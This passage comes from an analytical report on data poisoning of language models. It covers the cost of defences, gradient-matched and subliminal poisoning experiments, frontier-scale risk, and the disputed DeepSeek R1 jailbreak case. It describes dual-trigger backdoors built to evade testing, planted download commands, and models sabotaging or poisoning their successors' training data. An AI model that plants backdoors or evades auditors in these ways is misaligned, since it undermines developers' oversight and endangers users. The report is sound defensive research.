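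The table shows what share of the documents left after each defence are new. We assume that deduplication cuts the 40 old documents to 35, the near-copies to 5 and the news articles to 20, but leaves all the comments because the attacker has reworded them. The source rule keeps one document from each site.

| Defence | Near-copies on two sites | Reworded comments | Real news |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 60% |
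| Spike detector | 60%, with an alarm | 60%, with an alarm | 60%, with an alarm |
| Deduplication within the subject | 13% | 63% | 36% |
| One document per site | 6% | 67% | 60% |

Deduplication and the source rule both work well against the careless attacker. Against the careful one they do slightly worse than nothing, because they remove some of the honest documents and none of the comments. Deduplication also removes two thirds of the real news. (An extraction program that left out comment sections would stop the comments before any of these rules applied.)

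These shares understate the danger because only about a third of the honest documents are likely to state any one fact. If every planted document gives a false founding year and 13 of the old ones give the true year, 82% of the statements are false before any defence is applied.

A better check would compare what the old and new documents say. Articles about the fire would add a new event and mostly repeat the company's founding year, whereas the planted documents would contradict it. The developer could hold back new claims that contradict older ones on facts that can't change, such as a founding year or a birthplace. This would not work for facts that can change, such as who the chief executive is or where the headquarters is, because a sudden contradiction there is often correct.

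### Checking claims against a knowledge base

The best measured results come from medicine. The researchers who ran the medical poisoning attack on the Pile also built a program that screens a model's answers, so it does not require finding the poison in the training data. According to TechSpot, the program recognises medical terms in the output and checks phrases against a validated biomedical knowledge graph, a network of terms and the relations between them. Prompt engineering and instruction tuning had failed to repair the poisoned models.

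Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, report that the screen flagged about 92 of every 100 harmful passages (a recall of 91.9%). Its F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged passages that are harmful), was 85.7%. This implies a precision of about 80%, so about one in five flagged passages was harmless.

Precision depends on how common harmful passages are. If half the test passages were harmful, these figures imply that the screen flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. In ordinary use, perhaps one answer in 100 is harmful. At the same error rates, the screen would correctly flag about 92 of every 10,000 answers and wrongly flag more than 2,200. It would still be useful for choosing which answers to check again, but a hospital could not simply block every flagged answer.

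The check is also likely to be weakest for the rarest subjects. A knowledge graph contains what experts have already recorded, so it may lack true statements about a rare disease or a new treatment, and a screen that treats missing relations as suspect will flag those statements. Few fields outside medicine have a validated graph. General knowledge bases include Nvidia's founding year, but they have little or nothing on many small companies, local politicians and little-used libraries.

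### Training separate models and voting

Researchers developed partition-and-vote methods for classifiers, where they can give a mathematical guarantee. The developer splits the training data into parts, puts each document in exactly one, trains a separate model on each part, and uses the answer that gets the most votes. One poisoned document can influence only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the right answer to the attacker's, which narrows the gap between them by two. If the right answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂ when the data is clean, the result is safe from m poisoned documents whenever

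n₁ − n₂ > 2m.

To protect against 250 poisoned documents, the number that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, a developer would need a lead of more than 500 votes and therefore at least 501 models. If the developer divided OLMo 3's 5.93 trillion training tokens among them, each would get about 12 billion. Souly and colleagues' smallest model, which has 600 million parameters, received about that many in its standard runs. The developer would replace one capable model with hundreds of weak ones and have to run them all to answer a question.

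For rare facts, the method fails even with an unlimited budget. Forty honest documents would reach at most 40 of the 501 models, and 60 false ones would reach at most 60. Each of those models would generally receive only one such document, which is far too little for a small model to learn a fact from. Most of the votes would therefore be guesses, and the method would block the planted fact only because it also kept the models from learning the true one.

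Splitting the data by website instead of by document could help against some attackers. A site with thousands of pages would then influence only one model, and the guarantee would apply to the number of poisoned sites. But it would not help against an attacker who posts comments on 60 sites. Nobody appears to have tried this approach on a large language model.

### Combining retrieved pages

Voting takes much less computation when a chatbot reads live pages. The model answers the question from each retrieved page separately, and the system combines the answers so one persuasive page cannot override the rest. This requires extra calls to the model, and it works better for questions with short factual answers than for those that require information from several pages.

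The protection from majority voting depends on how many genuine pages the search returns. If two of five results are planted, three genuine pages that agree outvote them. If three are planted, the false answer wins, and in a data void the vote for it is unanimous because the search returns no genuine pages. A vote would often have chosen the false answer in the PoisonedRAG experiments too, because most of the retrieved passages were planted.

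*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) takes the opposite approach and treats suspicious agreement among retrieved documents as a warning sign. Its method, TRACE, looks for words that recur across the documents and strongly influence the answer, then checks how they affect the model's prediction. TRACE works less well when the attacker plants only a few documents, and it does not cover attacks that use a single one.

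According to the study, an attacker who plants fewer documents also succeeds less often. That is reasonable where honest pages compete with the planted ones, but Guerra and colleagues found that one page may be enough in a data void.

TRACE also has a problem with false alarms, which the study acknowledges. If one question in 1,000 is under attack, a detector that catches 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 5% of ordinary questions would raise about 55 false alarms for every attack it catches.

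A system can also decline to answer when too few sources support an answer. For the invented supplement Ulvexa, the right answer would have been that only the seller had written about it. The rule has to count independent publishers rather than pages, because an attacker can publish enough pages to pass any threshold.

A strict threshold would make a chatbot much less useful, though. Most entities in English Wikipedia have ten links or fewer, so a rule that required more than ten supporting articles could prevent the chatbot from answering questions about most of the subjects in its training data. Answering with a warning that lists the few sources would be more useful than refusing, but the user would still have to notice the warning and decide whether to trust the sources.

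### The cost to honest rare text

All of these rules remove or discount true information, mostly about subjects that already have little coverage. A corroboration rule, for example, would remove or discount the only page about a village's history because it has no second source. If such a rule reduced the documents about a fact from 100 to 10, the trend that Kandpal and colleagues found for BLOOM suggests that accuracy would fall by about ten percentage points.

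Keeping only one document per site would do more harm to small languages. Most of the web text in many of them comes from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia, so this rule could remove most of their text. Requiring agreement with English sources would preserve more, but only on subjects English speakers had already written about.

Attackers could also exploit the rules. Someone who wanted to keep a scandal out of a model's training data could publish large amounts of obvious junk about it, so that the spike detector goes off and the developer discards the honest reporting along with the junk. Fendley and colleagues call poisoning by deletion understudied, and an automatic filter would give outsiders a way to attempt it.

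Giving good text more weight may be safer than removing bad text, because an obscure subject then gains coverage instead of losing it. OLMo 3's developers already repeat their highest-scoring pages up to seven times. If a developer repeated only trusted pages about the small company in the example seven times, the 40 honest documents would count as 280, and the 60 false ones would fall from 60% of the total to 18%. But someone has to decide which pages to trust, and repeating a few pages heavily has drawbacks in training. No published experiment appears to have tested this as a defence against poisoning.

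### Poison that never mentions its target

A defence that compares documents about a subject cannot find poisoned documents that are not about that subject. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) taught models a secret response to a secret prompt without putting the complete pair anywhere in the training text. They wanted to help dataset owners detect whether someone had trained a model on their data, but an attacker could use the same method.

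The secret prompt was 256 random tokens, and the response was one to ten more. The researchers took a model that was already trained and calculated its gradient on the secret, which is the direction in which training on the secret would change the model's parameters. They then searched for other texts that would push the parameters the same way, by maximising

cos(g_secret, g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ),

where g_secret is the gradient for the secret and g₁ to gₙ are the gradients for the poisoned texts. The cosine is highest when the two directions match. A new model that trains on these texts changes roughly as if it had trained on the secret itself.

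When poison made up 0.003% of the training tokens, the correct response tokens were always among a 1.4-billion-parameter model's 20 most likely tokens. The rate was 80% for a model with 360 million parameters and 20% for one with 135 million. Further training on a billion clean tokens did not change these rates. Appearing in the top 20 is enough to detect the use of a dataset, but it is a much weaker result than making the model write the response. In another test, the rate for one secret stayed at 25% when the researchers doubled the training data without adding poison, and fell to 20% when they quadrupled it. Adding clean data also had little effect on Souly and colleagues' triggers.

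A spike detector or a corroboration rule would be useless here, because the poisoned texts make no claim about any entity. A filter that scores single documents works very well. An Nvidia quality classifier rated every poisoned text as low quality, since the texts are mostly jumbled words. (The sample printed in the study repeats the last few word pieces of its secret, so the training text contains fragments of the secret but not the whole sequence.) Bouaziz and colleagues did not try to make the poison fluent, so it is unclear how much of its effect would remain if they did.

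Draganov and colleagues' own attack produces text that reads normally. They told a "teacher" model to love a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and to answer about 52,000 ordinary instructions concisely. They removed every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target, then every answer in which a language model detected any favourable sentiment. The remaining answers included "A software intermediary" as an explanation of an API. Other models trained on these answers, including models from different developers, still came to favour the target.

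The researchers then tested 11 defences on the data, including a control that removed examples at random. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target in response to 50 differently worded questions asking for its favourite. The informed judge was a language model that was given the target and a description of how the attack worked.

| Target | Random removal | Informed judge | Paraphrasing every answer |
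|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

No filter in the main tests flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples. The judge's low rate is partly a result of the test design, because the attackers had already used the same model to clean the data. The study calls the reductions from the judge and from paraphrasing marginal, but this understates the benefit of paraphrasing, which more than halved the poisoning's effect on this model for three of the four targets. Paraphrasing helped less on the larger GPT-4.1.

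Counting mentions of the target would not have helped, since the attackers had removed them. But the attack needs conditions that someone who only publishes on the web is unlikely to get. All the examples in the main experiments were poisoned, and when clean examples were mixed in, success depended on the fraction that was poisoned. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked about as well as one of 4,000 and 6,000, which is also 40% poisoned. A likely reason, given in a reader's comment on the team's blog post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, is that the attack tries to change the model's behaviour in general, so all the clean examples counteract it, which they would not do with a rare trigger. The targets were also famous, so the experiments do not show whether an obscure target would be easier to attack.

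Testing the finished model was more successful than filtering the data. When the researchers asked open-weight models directly about their favourite things, a judge flagged as suspicious every evaluation of a model with the simple version of the attack, but also 30% of those of an unpoisoned model. Direct questions worked much less well on a version in which mentions of Reagan triggered a preference for Catholicism. A developer testing for planted attitudes to obscure subjects would also have millions of subjects to ask about. The developer could use document counts to narrow the list, for example to entities whose coverage had doubled since the last model, but would then miss any target that the poison never named.

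## How serious the threat is for frontier language models

No published experiment appears to have poisoned the pretraining of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time). Estimates of the risk therefore have to rely on experiments on much smaller models, developers' statements about their own training, and a few disputed incidents. The risk also depends on whether attackers would choose this method, since it is much easier to plant a web page for a chatbot to find when it searches.

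### How far the tests are from frontier training

The largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. OpenAI and Anthropic do not usually publish such figures, but Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model. It has 405 billion parameters, about 31 times as many, and trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as many. Current frontier models may be larger still.

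Relative to its size, however, Llama 3.1 405B trained on just under 40 tokens per parameter, which is within the range that Souly and colleagues tested. The small models that developers sell alongside their flagships are further from the tested conditions. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on OLMo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens would get about 850 tokens per parameter.

The tested models were also dense, meaning they use all their parameters to process every token. Many recent large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. It is unclear whether this makes a rare pattern easier or harder to plant.

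| Difference | Largest pretraining tests | Frontier training | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 13 billion parameters, or 7 billion with post-training | Probably hundreds of billions or more | Helps the attacker if larger models learn more from each example |
| Amount of text | 260 billion tokens | Probably 15 trillion tokens or more | Small for invented triggers, but protects well-covered subjects |
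| Filtering | Poison added directly to the training data | Several stages of filtering | Hinders the attacker |
| Synthetic data | Little or none besides the poison | Part of the mix | Mostly hinders the attacker |
| Post-training | None, or fairly short | Much longer | Probably hinders the attacker |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes training data that mixes web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Anthropic cleaned this data with methods including deduplication and classification. OpenAI's public summary of GPT-6 Astra's training content mentions quality filtering, deduplication and safety filtering. OpenAI also follows signals from website owners who do not want their text used, but an attacker would not send such signals.

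If a developer replaces half of its web training data with private or synthetic text, about half as many planted pages should get in. But the developer will also have fewer honest web pages about an obscure subject, so the ratio of true to false statements may not change unless the new text covers the subject too.

The poisoned command-line agents were trained on only 200 reinforcement learning tasks, whereas Anthropic describes "substantial post-training" for Claude Sonnet 5.5. But reinforcement learning hardly weakened the backdoors that had survived fine-tuning, and thousands more tasks without the trigger might not weaken them much either.

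These differences leave a wide range for the number of poisoned documents an attack might need. The smallest dose at which the gibberish backdoor of Zhang and colleagues clearly survived post-training was a million tokens, or 0.001% of the data. That is about 600 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used, while the same fraction of 15 trillion tokens would be about 90,000. Most of the evidence on triggers favours the lower figure, but it comes mainly from models that had not gone through full post-training.

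### What developers and governments say

Anthropic, a partner in the 250-document study, wrote when it published the results that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It also argued that the finding was of limited use to attackers, because their main difficulty is getting any text into a training set. It added that an attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could simply make that page bigger.

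Getting text into the training data is probably the main obstacle, but one longer page may not be a good substitute for many pages. OLMo 3's filters remove very long pages, and a single page might also contribute to fewer training updates than 250 pages scattered through the data.

Anthropic called poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poison before the defender inspects the dataset and the finished model. But this order helps the defender only if they can detect the poison or its effects. In its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, Anthropic said it expects backdoors from deliberate poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch".

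Poisoning also weakens one of that report's main arguments for the model's safety. The argument is that people had used similar earlier models widely without seeing signs of dangerous goals, so the new model probably has none. But poisoned data could make a new model behave very differently from its predecessor even if the developer used the same training methods. Anthropic has safeguards against this kind of sabotage but says it cannot definitively rule it out.

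Anthropic has tested its auditing methods on models with planted faults. An automated audit found the problem in seven of ten models instructed to behave oddly. It also rated all four models trained to be subtly misaligned as worse than their ordinary versions. In another exercise, a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and cleared both harmless ones. The sabotaging models had not been trained to hide what they did. A backdoor triggered only by one phrase or file path would give an auditor far fewer chances to notice it.

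The report's overall verdict, that the risk is "very low but not negligible", covers harm caused largely by the model's own actions. It excludes threats in which people play the central role, so it is not an estimate of the risk from poisoned web pages. The report does include the danger that a model might poison its successors' training data, which Anthropic also lists in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. A model that helps prepare training data has a kind of access that someone posting on the web lacks.

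OpenAI's published descriptions are more general. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes "rigorous filtering" to maintain data quality and reduce potential risks. OpenAI also says that changes to the composition of the pretraining data contributed to GPT-6 Astra's better alignment. This control over the data should make poisoning harder, but there appears to be no public measure of how much planted text gets past the filters.

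Government-backed assessments range from concern to uncertainty. The UK AI Security Institute, another partner in the 250-document study, said in *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* that poisoning could be more feasible than people had believed, and called for more work on defences. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme, describes attacks on web-scale datasets as "theoretically feasible and increasingly practical". A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), which experts prepare for governments, included the 250-document result among its highlights.

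Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) were more cautious in the next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, writing that the feasibility of tampering with a model's development "has not been established" in practice. They report that researchers disagree about whether security measures will be enough to prevent it. Their definition of tampering includes hidden objectives as well as backdoors, so this judgement covers more than planted web pages. The judgement is also compatible with the more worried statements, because an attacker may be able to get text into a dataset without getting any useful behaviour out of the finished model.

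Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, argue that companies and governments have paid too little attention to secret changes in AI systems relative to model theft. They want the US standards agency NIST to write voluntary technical guidance on protecting models throughout development. They also propose government-led exercises in which security companies try to poison frontier models. If developers took part, these exercises could measure things outside researchers cannot, such as how much planted text passes a frontier developer's filters and whether its effects survive full post-training.

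### The DeepSeek R1 case

The best-known claim of a real attack concerns DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) reported that R1 would drop its restrictions if a user told it to research what Pliny said about "liberating" AI models and then to liberate itself. Pliny is a pseudonymous researcher who publishes jailbreaks, or prompts that make models ignore their safety rules. The prompt worked without an internet connection, so Figueroa and Pliny concluded that R1 had learned the behaviour during training from a public repository of jailbreaks for more than 25 models.

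The evidence for this attack is far from conclusive, though Banerjee and Aarne treat it as established. The article does not trace any document from the repository to R1's training data. It cites a social media post by Figueroa as confirmation, but no confirmation from DeepSeek. It also does not compare R1 with a similar model that was not trained on the repository. The prompt itself tells the model to break its rules, so it might have worked on such a model too.

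R1 may well have trained on Pliny's text, which was public and widely discussed. But people used the repository as a collection of working jailbreaks, so its presence in the training data would not prove that anyone had tried to poison R1. The article also presents the case as confirming a July 2024 prediction that poison would take about six months to appear in new models, but a single case with no known date of inclusion in the training data cannot establish that delay.

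A similar case from the same period shows how easily people can confuse poisoned training data with text a model finds through search. The technology news site The Stack reported that Pliny had used an 11-word prompt to make Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max produce obscene song lyrics. Some observers called this training-data poisoning, but Pliny said the prompt worked because the model's search tool found instructions Pliny had published months earlier. Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks classified it as indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads. He added that the same text could become data poisoning if a later model trained on it.

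Another security researcher told The Stack that Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to make racist remarks in 2016, was a precedent. Tay learned them from its conversations with users, so it is a poor guide to whether planted web pages can get through a modern training pipeline. The pump.fun scam is closer to a real attack, but researchers have not traced the scammers' pages to any model's training data.

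To confirm an attack on pretraining, someone would have to find the planted text in the training data and show that a model trained without it behaves differently. For a closed model, usually only the developer can do this. A lack of confirmed cases would therefore be weak evidence that nobody has tried, or even that nobody has succeeded.

### Four possible attacks

The number of documents an attack needs matters less if the result is useless or easy to detect. The estimates in the table are rough, especially for survival, because researchers have tested these attacks on different models and measured success differently.

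| Attack | Planted documents needed | Chance of surviving post-training | Detection | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False fact about an obscure person or firm | Perhaps dozens to hundreds | Unknown | Hard for the developer, easy for the victim | Usually small |
| Tilt towards a product | Perhaps 10,000 short comments or more | Low in the largest models tested | Moderately easy | Sales, if the tilt is large enough |
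| Action set off by a trigger | Hundreds to hundreds of thousands | Poor with few documents, good with many | Very hard before anyone uses it | Potentially very large |
| Changed view on a heavily covered topic | Probably hundreds of thousands or more | Uncertain | Easy | Influence over many people |

Planting a false fact about an obscure person probably takes fewer poisoned documents than any other attack that would be useful without a trigger. The developer is unlikely to notice it, but the victim can find it by asking the chatbot about themselves. Timing is also a problem for the attacker, because a false story about a candidate in a local election is of little use if the first model to repeat it is released after the vote.

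A company that poisoned training data to make a model favour its product would struggle to tell a small effect from that of honest reviews. In the largest model that Graf and colleagues tested, the smallest dose of poison shifted preferences by only 2.3 percentage points after instruction tuning. Competitors could also test the model's preferences in the same way and complain.

A triggered action could be far more valuable to an attacker. The planted command studied by Hu and colleagues downloads and runs a script from a fixed web address. The attacker can rewrite that script months or years after planting the text, even once the developer has released the model, so the long delay before release is less of a handicap. But once someone discovers the address, companies can block it and developers can search their stored training data for it.

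Banerjee and Aarne describe how an attacker could keep a backdoor from activating during testing by requiring two triggers at once. For example, a coding model might plant a vulnerability only when it sees both signs of American software and the name of a particular company. They consider systematic political bias the least worrying way to subvert a model, because ordinary evaluations can detect it fairly easily. They are most concerned about "secret loyalties", where a model works towards an attacker's goals in many situations without any trigger, though they judge that current models lack the abilities this would require.

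### What else an attacker could do

An attacker who plants pages for live search can check within days whether they work, then revise them. This feedback makes a big difference even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed. If every attempt has an independent chance p of working, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 20%, an attacker has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Someone revising a web page could make ten attempts in a few months, but doing so through pretraining data would take five years if the developer pretrains a new model every six months. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker who can see what went wrong improves with practice, and this widens the advantage of attacking through live search.

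An attacker can test pretraining poison on open models and public filters, but these may differ from those the target uses. If the attack fails, the attacker usually can't tell whether the crawler missed the poisoned pages, a filter removed them, or post-training erased their effect.

Kevin Breen of the security company Immersive Labs told The Stack that breaking into Google's or OpenAI's training data would be incredibly difficult, whereas poisoning the outside sources that a model fetches would be much easier. His comparison overstates the difficulty of poisoning training data through the web, because publishing pages for crawlers to collect is much easier than breaking in. But he is probably right that most attackers would prefer to poison the sources a model fetches.

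Other attacks don't rely on the web crawl. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom attackers might infiltrate, though there is less research on how practical this is. Poison added during fine-tuning is followed by less training that could weaken its effect. An attacker who wants to run code on programmers' computers can also register a package under a name that models already invent, without changing any model.

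Unlike poisoned search results, pretraining poison keeps working after the original pages disappear, and the model's answer contains no link that might reveal the source. It can also affect a model without web access, such as a coding agent on a company's closed network. An attacker can't use live search there, so they might accept the delay and uncertainty of poisoning pretraining data. The trigger would still have to appear on that network, as an ordinary file path might.

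Pages that someone publishes for live search may also enter a training set later with no extra effort, so false claims about obscure subjects could end up in pretraining data even if nobody tries to poison that data.

### Does scale favour the attacker?

The news site heise online's *Data Poison in LLMs* takes an alarmed view of the 250-document result, concluding that developers can no longer rely on the size of their datasets for protection. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* adds that planting a few hundred documents takes far less work than defending against them.

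The value of the target strengthens the argument. If the number of documents needed to poison a model stays constant while models gain users and abilities, an attacker can achieve more with the same effort in each generation. Many developers start from the same Common Crawl archives, so one set of poisoned pages might reach several models. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a 2028 scenario in which Chinese intelligence officers compromise a coding agent by flooding public code repositories. In the scenario, a few such agents write most new American code, so one poisoned model introduces vulnerabilities across the economy.

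Post-training, one of the main obstacles to an attack, might also become less effective as models grow. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models retain rare associations better through post-training, but the evidence on model size is mixed and comes from models far below frontier scale.

The argument does not extend to every kind of poison. The documents in the 250-document result planted an invented trigger, whereas many of the Pravda network's articles concern a heavily reported war, so unpoisoned text about it can dilute their effect. This difference weakens Heise online's suggestion that the result makes the network more threatening than people had thought.

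The opposing case is that an attacker has to pass every obstacle in turn. If planted text had a 30% chance of getting through the filters in sufficient quantity, then a 30% chance of teaching the model the behaviour, and that behaviour had a 30% chance of surviving post-training, the attack would succeed less than 3% of the time. These percentages are invented, but they show how several imperfect defences can combine into a strong one. Attacks on factual answers often face a further obstacle, because a chatbot that searches the web may find current pages that contradict what it learned in training.

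An attacker with the resources to overcome these obstacles may also have better options. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, the officers first steal employees' credentials and use them to study the company's data filters. People with that much access might be able to change the training data directly. They could still prefer to poison public repositories, since changes inside the company might leave a record and the stolen access might not last.

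For false facts, product promotion and propaganda, the case against treating data poisoning as a serious threat is more convincing. Manipulating live search results is faster and easier to adjust than poisoning training data, and for famous topics it doesn't require the attacker to outweigh all the honest text in a training set. Triggered actions are harder to dismiss, because honest web pages and clean post-training may never contradict the planted command.

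The main protection against triggered actions may currently be the number of poisoned documents they require. Hu and colleagues' agents reliably carried out the planted command only after pretraining on roughly 500,000 poisoned documents. It would be hard to publish that many without anyone noticing that they all pointed to the same address. If a frontier model needed only a few thousand, a patient government could probably produce and spread them. Nobody has trained a poisoned agent large enough to show how many a frontier model would need.
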